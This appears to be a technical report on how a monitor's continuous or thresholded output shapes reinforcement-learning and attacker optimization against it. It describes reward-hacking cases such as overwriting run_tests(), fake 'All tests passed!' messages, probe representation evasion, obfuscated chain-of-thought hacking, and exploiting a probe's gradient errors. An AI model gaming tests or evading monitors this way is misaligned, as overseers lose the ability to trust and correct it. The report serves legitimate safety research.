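# Continuous and thresholded monitors: what a monitor's output gives to an optimizer

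## Monitors, scores and the processes that optimize against them

A monitor is a system that scores or flags an AI system's behavior, text or internal activations. Developers run monitors on models in use to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or a model that has strayed from its task, and during training to catch a model that has found a way to cheat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

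A monitor can output a continuous score, meaning a number on a fine scale such as 0 to 1, or only a yes/no verdict. The choice is largely a matter of convenience for a person reading a log, but it matters much more when an optimizer receives the output. An optimizer is a process that changes behavior in response to the output, and the two considered here are a training run and an outside attacker. The type of output affects how much either can learn about the monitor's mistakes.

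### What monitors read

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. The simplest kind multiplies them by learned weights, averages the result over all tokens and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate versions, developed to detect cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models. Probes add little computation because the monitored model has already done most of it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for the company Reflection AI, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, that has about 350,000 trainable parameters and reads a model with roughly 500 billion.

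A developer can instead ask a second language model to read the text and grade it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, prompted a large model for a whole number from 0 to 10, where 0 means a genuine attempt at the task and 10 means an answer aimed entirely at manipulating the evaluation. This costs more, and Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction may double the cost if the grader is about as capable as the model it watches. The grader's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for two common cheats in an OpenAI training run. It caught 95% of them when it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out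 before it answers, and 60% when it could read only actions and outputs.

Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces the usual recipe to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the scale has no natural zero or cutoff. In this report, "learned judge" means either a reward model, which gives a number, or a language model that gives a grade or a verdict.

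### From a score to a verdict

The operator turns a score into a verdict by picking a threshold τ, and the monitor flags every case whose score exceeds τ. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. For a judge that awards credit, a positive is an accepted answer, so the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

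The following made-up example has ten answers to a programming task. Six are honest attempts and four cheat by tampering with the tests.

| Answer | Type | Score | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | 0.03 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | honest | 0.08 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | honest | 0.15 | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | honest | 0.22 | pass | pass | pass |
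| 5 | cheat | 0.35 | pass | pass | flag |
| 6 | honest | 0.41 | pass | pass | flag |
| 7 | cheat | 0.58 | pass | flag | flag |
| 8 | honest | 0.66 | pass | flag | flag |
| 9 | cheat | 0.83 | flag | flag | flag |
| 10 | cheat | 0.95 | flag | flag | flag |

At a threshold of 0.75, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses two of the four cheats. At 0.50, it misses one cheat and flags one of the six honest answers. At 0.30, it catches every cheat but flags two honest answers. No threshold classifies all ten answers correctly, because the scores of the cheats and the honest answers overlap.

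Operators usually set the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate. They score a set of acceptable cases and place the threshold so that only the target share, often 1% or 5%, scores above it. This is unreliable when the set is small. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator needs at least 59 independent acceptable cases to certify a rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence, even with the threshold at the highest score among them. (Fifty-nine is the smallest number of cases for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.) When a judge returns only whole numbers, many cases tie, and Alfano and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold by one step can then overshoot the target.

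The same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms appears in real monitors. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity. Moving from the stricter of two thresholds to the looser raised recall from 67.6% to 78.7% and the share of harmless requests flagged from 2.0% to 5.7%. A threshold's false-positive rate may also change on a different kind of data. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on general examples of deception and set one threshold for a 10% false-positive rate on data of that kind. That threshold flagged about 40% of acceptable programming answers. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks.

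### How a training run responds to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a distribution π that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop as sampling outputs and rating them with a reward model. The rating can also come from a program that runs tests on code. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced a popular version of the loop called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step of GRPO goes as follows.

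1. Take a question and sample a group of G answers from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and Wong and colleagues used 16.
2. Give each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Adjust the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, with a limit on how strongly a single update can push.

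In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, an answer earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes every test. Suppose a group of four answers earns 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 1.30, so the successful answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four had compiled but failed the tests, each would have earned 0.5 and every advantage would have been zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group. A group with identical rewards therefore contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer is wrong.

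GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it needs only the reward of each sampled answer, not its derivative. Anything that returns a number can therefore supply the reward, including a yes/no verdict counted as 1 or 0.

Most versions of the procedure also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers drawn from the current policy, of log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), and it is zero when the two policies agree. Training subtracts this quantity, times a coefficient β, from the objective. According to *DeepSeekMath*, such a penalty is meant to limit over-optimization of the reward model. But the penalty depends only on the distance from the reference policy, so it is the same for an honest improvement and a cheat that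 move the policy equally far. β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, and some recent training recipes leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Reward hacking and monitor evasion

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Wong and colleagues deliberately built such a flaw into their coding environment. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. The answer is then counted as passing even if its run_tests() does nothing.

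Suppose the group of four attempts is again sampled, this time on a problem too hard for the model. Three honest attempts fail and earn 0.5 each. The fourth answer is also wrong, but it overwrites run_tests() and earns 3.5. Its advantage is +1.73, the same as a correct solution would have received, so training makes the model more likely to overwrite the function again. Such hacks also occur where nobody has planted a flaw. While training a frontier model, Baker and colleagues found it exiting the program before all the tests had run, raising an exception that made the test framework skip tests, and rewriting a verification function so that it always returned true.

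A monitor can remove the incentive to hack, but only if it flags the hack. In the standard set-up of Wong and colleagues, a flagged answer loses 3.0, the same amount as the reward for correctness. The hack then earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so all four answers in the group tie. But suppose that one of many later samples overwrites run_tests() and also prints "All tests passed!", and that the message leads the monitor to classify the answer as honest. That answer keeps its 3.5, and training reinforces both the overwriting and the message.

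This is monitor evasion, which means learning to act or represent things in ways that make the monitor less accurate. The example is realistic, since Wong and colleagues found printed messages of this kind among the features of hacks that their judge missed. They distinguish two ways of evading a probe. In semantic evasion, the policy moves toward answers that the probe already misjudged before training began. In representation evasion, the model's activations shift so that the same text gets a lower score than it would have had from the original model. This change in score, called representation drift, lets researchers measure evasion that they could not see in the text. Baker and colleagues describe a related outcome for monitors that read the chain of thought. Once the monitor's output enters the reward, a model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its written reasoning, which they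 call obfuscated reward hacking.

### Two optimizers and what they see

Training can exploit a monitor's mistakes without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whatever scores well and tries a great many answers. The main experiments of Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each of 400 steps, about 100,000 per run. Training also changes the model's weights, and therefore the activations that a probe reads.

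An outside attacker is a person or program that sends requests to a deployed model and revises them until harmful help gets past the safeguards. The attacker can change only the input and usually has comparatively few tries, but may not need many. An automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built to generate training data got past a model's fixed defenses on half of 100 harmful cyber objectives, using at most 30 queries for each. Depending on how the system responds, a failed attempt might show the attacker a score or only that the request was blocked.

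Accuracy figures for monitors often exclude the effects of both optimizers. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against the model, their probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

The form of a monitor's output matters once an optimizer is present. In the ten made-up scores, a threshold of 0.75 gives answer 7, a cheat that scored 0.58, the same verdict as answer 1, an honest attempt that scored 0.03. The continuous score separates them, and this extra detail can help training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that rated answers from 0 to 10 with judges that answered true or false. Ratings produced fewer ties and had a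 modest advantage in training, leading to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Detailed scores can also expose the monitor's errors. Answer 5 is a cheat, yet its score of 0.35 is lower than those of honest answers 6 and 8, so an optimizer that receives the scores can learn to favor answers like 5. A threshold of 0.75 hides this error because all three answers pass, but a threshold of 0.50 exposes it again because the monitor flags answer 8 and passes answer 5. Wong and colleagues found that monitors that put more signal into the reward during training suppressed hacking better, but that models also learned to evade them more often. An optimizer can learn more from a finer output about both good behavior and the monitor's mistakes, so choosing how much of the score to give it means weighing these two effects.

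## What a threshold does to the gradient

A training run follows a gradient, which measures how fast an objective changes as each of the model's weights changes. Developers routinely train models on pass/fail rewards, even though almost every small change in what a monitor reads leaves its yes/no verdict the same. This works because the policy produces its outputs at random, so a small change in its weights slightly changes the probability of each output. The average verdict over all possible outputs therefore changes gradually, which gives training a slope to follow.

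### Four properties behind the word "smooth"

People call a monitor "smooth" for four different reasons, and each of these properties can change while the others stay the same.

Monitor outputs differ in how fine they are. A language model that grades answers, for example, can use whole numbers from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. The 0 to 100 scale is finer, but neither grade has a derivative with respect to the words of the answer.

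It also matters whether the monitor's output is differentiable with respect to what the monitor reads. Suppose a neural-network probe and a large set of decision trees read the same activations, and both can output thousands of different scores. A small change in an activation slightly changes the network's score. The trees' score stays constant until some activation crosses a branching value, and then it jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that gradient-based attacks on classifiers fail on such trees even when the attacker knows everything about them.

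Who can see the score or its derivative is a separate matter, because attackers can have different access to the same classifier. Cheng and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the classifier's weights and can compute derivatives, those who see only its scores, and those who see only its final decision.

The penalty can depend on the score in different ways. With a score s between 0 and 1, a training run could subtract 3s or 3s² from the reward. Both penalties are differentiable and both reveal s, but a score of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.6 under the first and 0.12 under the second.

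Thresholding a penalty changes two of these properties together. The penalty becomes a step function, and a training run that receives only rewards can no longer recover the score. The probe's score is still as fine-grained and differentiable as before, so an optimizer with access to the probe's weights can ignore the threshold and differentiate the score directly.

### Why the average verdict has a slope

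Let s(x) be the monitor's score for an output x, and let V(x) be 1 if s(x) is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. If s is continuous, a small change in x alters V only when s(x) equals τ. The derivative of V with respect to x is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold.

Training on verdicts changes the flag rate, which is the average of V over the policy's outputs. For a language model with weights θ and a limit on answer length, this is a finite sum over possible answers:

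F(θ) = Σ π(x; θ) · V(x)

If the monitor reads only text, θ appears only in the probabilities π(x; θ), which are smooth functions of the weights, so F is smooth too. A small change in the weights makes flagged answers slightly more or less common without changing the verdict on any answer. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses the same fact in robotics, where the objective can jump when two objects touch. Adding random noise to the actions makes the expected objective differentiable.

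### Two ways to estimate the slope

There are too many possible outputs to sum over, so training estimates the gradient from samples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey, derives the two standard methods for doing this. Let f(x) be the penalty for output x, which can be either a continuous score or a thresholded verdict.

The score-function method, also called REINFORCE, differentiates the probabilities. The slope of the average penalty is Σ f(x) · ∇π(x; θ), where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the weights. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, this equals Σ π(x; θ) · f(x) · ∇log π(x; θ), which is an average over the policy's own outputs. A training run can therefore sample outputs and average f(x) · ∇log π(x; θ). ("Score" in this name is a statistician's term for ∇log π and has no connection with a monitor's score.)

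The pathwise method differentiates the penalty instead. It requires writing each output as x = g(ε; θ), where ε is random noise that doesn't depend on the weights θ and g is differentiable. With ε held fixed, changing θ changes the output, which changes the penalty. The slope is the average of f′(x) · ∇g(ε; θ).

| | REINFORCE | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one sample | f(x) · ∇log π(x; θ) | f′(x) · ∇g(ε; θ) |
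| Factor from the monitor | the penalty's value | the penalty's derivative |
| Factor from the policy | change in the output's log-probability | movement of the output |
| Suitable penalties | any | differentiable only |
| Suitable outputs | discrete or continuous | continuous |
| Estimate for a yes/no verdict | correct on average, but noisy | zero for every sample |

REINFORCE gives the correct gradient only if changing the weights doesn't change which outputs are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average is θ/2, so its gradient with respect to θ is ½, but REINFORCE gives −½ because it leaves out the effect of moving the upper limit. A language model ordinarily meets the condition because it gives every token a probability above zero.

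Pathwise estimates are usually less noisy than REINFORCE estimates, though Mohamed and colleagues show that they can be noisier when the penalty varies sharply. A common way to reduce the noise in REINFORCE is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every penalty. The average of ∇log π is zero, so the baseline doesn't change the slope on average. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline.

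The pathwise method is hard to apply to text because no small change turns one token into another. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) is one attempt to get around this with an approximation.

A probe, however, reads activations, which change smoothly with the weights even when the text stays fixed. The full gradient of the average penalty therefore has an additional term, the average of ∇f for fixed text. Backpropagation through the monitor uses this term, while policy-gradient methods omit it. Thresholding makes this term zero almost everywhere, but the flag rate can then jump when a change in the weights moves some text's score across τ.

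A model can learn representation evasion even when training uses no gradient through the probe. Wong and colleagues trained a model against a thresholded probe with GRPO, which uses no derivatives of the reward. The model first learned semantic evasion, and later representation evasion as well. A plausible explanation is that updates making unflagged answers more likely also change the activations, but the result doesn't establish this.

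### A worked example

Suppose an output is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The monitor flags the output if x is above 0. Here x stands for the monitor's score minus the threshold, and m stands for the policy's only weight. The goal of training is to lower m.

The flag rate is Φ(m), the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. Its slope is φ(m), the height of the standard bell curve at m. If the penalty were x itself instead of a verdict, the average penalty would be m and its slope would be 1 everywhere.

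In the pathwise method, x = m + ε. A small increase in m raises x by the same amount but almost never changes the verdict, so every sample gives a slope estimate of zero, although the true slope is positive. Suh and colleagues show this with a step function and normal noise, and they note that the estimates also have zero variance. Agreement between the estimates is therefore a misleading sign of their reliability.

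For REINFORCE, ∇log π is x − m, so each sample contributes V(x) · (x − m). At m = 0, the unflagged half of the samples contributes nothing. The flagged half lies on average 0.798 above the mean, so the average contribution over all samples is 0.399, which is φ(0).

The table shows how the example changes as the policy's mean moves away from the threshold. The sample rows give the number of samples at which a REINFORCE estimate that uses the average penalty as its baseline has a typical error as small as the slope itself.

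| | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs flagged | 50% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| Slope with a verdict | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| Slope with penalty x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Samples needed with a verdict | 1 | 42 | about 32,000 |
| Samples needed with penalty x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that any of 16 samples goes unflagged | over 99.9% | 31% | 0.05% |

A threshold therefore concentrates the signal near the line without removing it anywhere, since φ(m) is positive for every m. How much the noise matters depends on m. At m = 0, learning from verdicts takes slightly fewer samples than learning from the graded penalty, because a verdict limits the influence of extreme values of x. At m = 2 it takes about twenty times as many, and at m = 4 it is close to hopeless for a run that samples a few hundred outputs per step.

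The slope is also 0.054 at m = −2, where the monitor flags only 2.3% of outputs, so penalizing verdicts puts little pressure on a policy that mostly passes. A penalty equal to the score x keeps pushing m down at the same rate. This is useful if lower scores below the threshold still mean better behavior, and harmful if they mostly reflect the monitor's mistakes.

### Groups with no signal

If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same verdict, the monitor's penalty cancels out. Training on that group then proceeds as though the monitor were absent, even if the answers differ in task reward.

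If the monitor flags a share q of the policy's outputs, all G answers in a group get the same verdict with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of 16, that probability is 44% when the monitor flags 5% of outputs and 85% when it flags 1%. A strict threshold can therefore leave most groups without any signal about a rare behavior.

The same arithmetic applies to pass/fail rewards for correctness. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used 215,608 mathematics problems that a small language model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of 8 attempts would be all correct or all incorrect, as would 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 recorded attempts had the same result, so larger groups would not help unless the model's success rate changed.

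Bay and Yearick also prove how much a mixed group contributes. If k of its G answers pass, the GRPO update (before the limit on its size and the KL penalty) is

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average ∇log π of the passing answers − average ∇log π of the failing ones).

The factor on the left is the standard deviation of the group's verdicts. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.24 when one answer in 16 passes, and zero when all the verdicts are the same. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise concludes that the signal from pass/fail rewards is strongest at a success rate of one half.

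Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the effect of a rare exception. Suppose the monitor flags 15 of 16 answers and their other rewards are equal. The unflagged answer has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. These numbers are the same whether a flag subtracts 3.0 or 0.3 from the reward. If the exception is a cheat that the monitor missed, the update strongly reinforces it. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division, which reduces the factor for this group from 0.24 to 0.06.

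Graded penalties avoid identical rewards, but the division can make training respond as strongly to noise in the monitor as to meaningful differences in score. If the other rewards are equal, sixteen scores between 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as sixteen scores spread in the same pattern between 0 and 1.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. Bay and Yearick compared the three methods in a simulation of 6,000 problems, each with a one-parameter policy instead of a language model. DAPO improved fastest on the hardest problems but needed 3.5 times as many samples. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes further remedies, including a method that constructs advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token when all the rewards are identical. Such a method keeps the weights changing, but it can't show which answers the monitor would score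 higher.

Practitioners run into this problem as training succeeds, because more groups contain only correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends logging, from the first step, the share of groups whose rewards are all the same. It suggests using either a reward with a range of values or an algorithm that rejects such groups.

### When the signal vanishes

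A group of 16 can lack a signal by chance even when the expected slope is large enough to use. The expected slope itself approaches zero when nearly all of the policy's likely outputs get the same verdict. This happens because, as Mohamed and colleagues show in general terms, the slope with respect to a weight equals the covariance between the penalty and ∇log π. Its square therefore can't exceed the variance of the penalty times the variance of ∇log π. A verdict has variance q(1 − q), where q is the flag rate, and this variance shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

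Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related limit for language models. For a single prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most

6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's raw outputs. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula. A policy that the monitor always flags can therefore be as stuck as one that it never flags. A policy that always gives the same answer is a special case, because its reward has no spread under any monitor.

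The limit applies to continuous scores too. If all of a policy's likely answers score close to 0.9, a penalty proportional to the score is nearly the same for all of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to very slow learning for this reason, and that the same reward model can give a strong signal to one language model and a weak one to another. A fine-grained score helps only if the policy's outputs receive different scores. GRPO partly offsets this problem by dividing by the standard deviation, but this also magnifies small errors in the scores.

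Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, a considerable share of prompts had almost no spread in reward despite a low average reward, and reinforcement learning improved the reward on those prompts very little. Raising the learning rate and encouraging more varied outputs did not adequately fix this. A short phase of supervised training on example answers beforehand worked better. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward obtained with examples for all of them. With a thresholded monitor, training on a few acceptable answers could help in the same way, by leading the policy to produce some outputs on the acceptable side of the threshold.

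### Moving the threshold or replacing the step

An operator who has the continuous score can restore the signal by moving the threshold toward the policy's current outputs. In the worked example, a policy at m = 4 learns almost nothing from a threshold at 0. With the threshold at 4, the monitor flags half of the policy's outputs and the slope is 0.399. The operator can then lower the threshold as m falls. If a policy rarely triggers the monitor, the operator has to start with a lower threshold, which is why Wong and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a way to put more signal into the reward.

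A threshold that always splits the group in half has two drawbacks. It penalizes half the answers even when all are acceptable, and it reveals more of the score. If the monitor flags an output at a threshold of 3 and passes it at 4, the score must lie between 3 and 4. Drawing a random threshold for each output has a similar effect, because the chance of a flag then rises gradually with the score.

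An optimizer can sometimes recover a continuous quantity from a monitor that returns only labels. Cheng and colleagues start from an image and move in a chosen direction until the classifier's label changes, then locate the boundary by binary search. The distance to the boundary usually varies continuously with the direction, so an attacker can minimize it using labels alone. The method requires arbitrarily small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words.

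Another option is to replace the step with a differentiable curve, the simplest being 1 / (1 + exp(−x/T)), where T sets the width of the transition. A large T gives a usable derivative over a broad range but approximates the verdict poorly. As T shrinks, the approximation improves, but the derivative becomes tiny except very close to the threshold. With m = 2 and T = 0.01, the true slope is still about 0.054, but in 84% of batches of 16, no sample falls within 0.1 of the threshold and the pathwise estimate is below 0.005. In the remaining batches the estimate can be much too large, because the derivative reaches 25 at the threshold.

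Suh and colleagues call this problem empirical bias. The estimator is correct on average, but a typical batch gives a wrong estimate with little visible noise. How much this matters in practice depends on the task. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in simple discontinuous problems. On standard simulated robotics tasks, however, they got strong results by controlling the noise at each time step, without treating jumps specially.

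An optimizer that has only verdicts can also train a differentiable model to predict them and use that model's gradient. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, describe this as a standard step for systems that generate images or molecules when the reward isn't differentiable. The developer trains a reward model and then backpropagates through it. This requires enough examples with verdicts, and Uehara and colleagues warn that optimizing against a learned reward can lead to samples unlike the reward model's training data, where the model gives high scores to poor outputs. The gradient may therefore lead to outputs that exploit the learned model's mistakes instead of the original monitor's.

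## Training by backpropagation through the monitor

An optimizer that has the monitor's weights can compute the derivative of the score with respect to each of the monitor's inputs. A training run can backpropagate this derivative into the policy's weights, so it doesn't need trial and error to find what improves the score. The derivative reflects the monitor's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

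### The gradient of a mistake

Write the monitor's score for an output x as

s(x) = q(x) + e(x),

where q is the quantity that the monitor should measure, such as the quality of an answer or the severity of a cheat, and e is the monitor's error. Derivatives add, so

∇s(x) = ∇q(x) + ∇e(x).

The optimizer receives only the sum, and that score doesn't determine how much of a step in that direction would change q and how much would change only e.

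A small error can have a steep gradient. If e(x) = 0.01 · sin(1000x), the score is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the slope of the error reaches 10. Accuracy tests measure the size of the error on test cases, not its slope. An optimizer gains little from an oscillating error like this one, because the error adds at most 0.01 to the score. Errors that keep the same slope over a long distance are more dangerous, and linear probes have such errors.

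### What the derivative of a linear probe reveals

Suppose a probe reads a vector of activations h and outputs a score s = w·h + b. The gradient of s with respect to h is w for every text. Converting s to a number between 0 and 1 changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A step in h of a given length lowers the score most if it points opposite to w, and a step at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

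In many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to w. The cosine of the angle between w and a random direction averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096, a common width for a mid-sized language model. A random step therefore changes the score by about 1/64 as much as a step of the same length along w, and half the time it changes the score in the wrong direction. An optimizer can do better by measuring how the score changes along k random, mutually perpendicular directions and combining the results. The combined direction has a typical cosine of √(k/d) with w, which is about 0.06 after 16 measurements and 0.5 after 1,024. Recovering w completely takes 4,096 measurements, while backpropagation gives it in one pass.

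These figures exaggerate the advantage in a real training run, because a policy's outputs don't vary equally in all directions. But uneven variation also hides some of the monitor's errors from an optimizer that receives only scores. In a made-up example, a probe's score is s = 0.6t + 0.8u, where t measures actual cheating and u is an irrelevant feature of the activations. Across ordinary outputs, t has a standard deviation of 1 and u has one of 0.1. Cheating accounts for 98% of the variance in the score, so the probe would look excellent on a test set. But its gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit down this gradient lowers the score by 1, of which 0.36 comes from less cheating and 0.64 from the irrelevant feature.

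A policy-gradient run must estimate the same slopes from samples. Suppose training can move the averages of t and u while their spread stays the same. The typical error of a REINFORCE estimate is as small as the slope after 2 samples for t and 58 samples for u. Backpropagation gives both slopes exactly from one sample. Sampling noise therefore makes the monitor's error harder to exploit, but a run that samples hundreds of outputs per step would still find it.

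### Image generators trained on differentiable scores

Image generators provide the clearest evidence because the whole path from their weights to the score can be differentiable. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps. Each step's output is a smooth function of the previous step's output, and the scorer is usually a neural network that takes the finished image as input.

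*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method of this kind. One update goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt and some random noise, and run the generator's 50 steps to produce an image.
2. Score the image with a frozen scorer.
3. Backpropagate from the score through the scorer and the sampling steps to the generator's weights.
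4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the score.

Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can become enormous. Backpropagating through only the last step took less compute and worked better. On a scorer trained on human preferences, the original Stable Diffusion model averaged 0.270. Training raised this to 0.303 with all 50 steps and to 0.347 with only the last.

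Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. A network scored the images by predicting how people would rate their beauty from 1 to 10. The fastest version of DRaFT raised this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which took 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4.

The images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Heavy dropout in the scorer, which randomly disables most of its units at each evaluation, did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images preserved more variety but lowered the beauty score and could make the images overly stylized.

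Another experiment made the gap between q and e visible. Clark and colleagues gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when a standard image classifier labeled the result a cat. The trained generator kept the mouse's shape and added cat-like textures. The classifier's "cat" score rose even though the animal had not become a cat, which suggests that the classifier relies heavily on texture. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, long training filled the pictures with fine texture and produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

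Gains on one scorer also carried over only partly to another. Training on a different preference scorer, PickScore, raised the original scorer's score from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on the original scorer. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in preference, because the two scorers learned from different people's choices.

Developers have since made the method practical for larger generators. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) run all the sampling steps without storing what backpropagation would need, then recompute only a few to build the gradient. This limits memory use and the number of derivatives multiplied together. They trained three generators for 250 or 300 updates against one preference scorer, and scores from four other learned scorers also rose.

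Short runs that follow the derivative can therefore bring real improvements. However, learned scorers may share errors, and Clark and colleagues note that PickScore and the preference scorer they used are both versions of the same image–text model. Testing whether images contain the requested objects, colors and positions is a more independent check. Wang and colleagues applied this test to only one generator, and its score rose from 63.3 to 69.9.

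### Hacking with and without the derivative

Withholding the monitor's derivative doesn't prevent reward hacking, because image generators trained with policy gradients, which don't use that derivative, also hack their rewards. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show that a generator trained with GRPO to render legible text produced the text, but in noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) rewarded a generator for including the right objects in the right arrangement and found that it simplified the background or left it out.

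This is to be expected if both methods follow the same gradient. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods for training image generators on rewards can be written as estimates of one target, the direction in which a partly finished image should move to raise its expected final reward. Methods that use the reward's derivative give estimates with little noise, but many are badly biased at early sampling steps, where they score a blurry prediction of the finished image. Methods that use only the reward are unbiased, but their noise grows at later steps.

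In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) give the closest comparison of policy-gradient training and backpropagation. They trained generators that take 5 or 8 steps to imitate slower ones that take 50 or 256. The reward was the similarity between the fast and slow generators' images, measured by either one pretrained image network or four. Both methods used the same rewards, starting weights and training budget. The results were judged by FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group (lower is better). The table shows the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

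| Image set | Networks in the reward | FID with policy gradient | FID with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet | four | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| COCO | one | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO | four | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

Policy-gradient training had the better average in all four comparisons, although the difference in the second row is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the derivative, because the backpropagation runs also went back through only some of the sampling steps, added no noise during sampling, and used a third of the learning rate on ImageNet. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also found over-optimization in their own policy-gradient training. When they extended a run to two and a half times its planned length, the images developed artifacts that the reward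 did not penalize.

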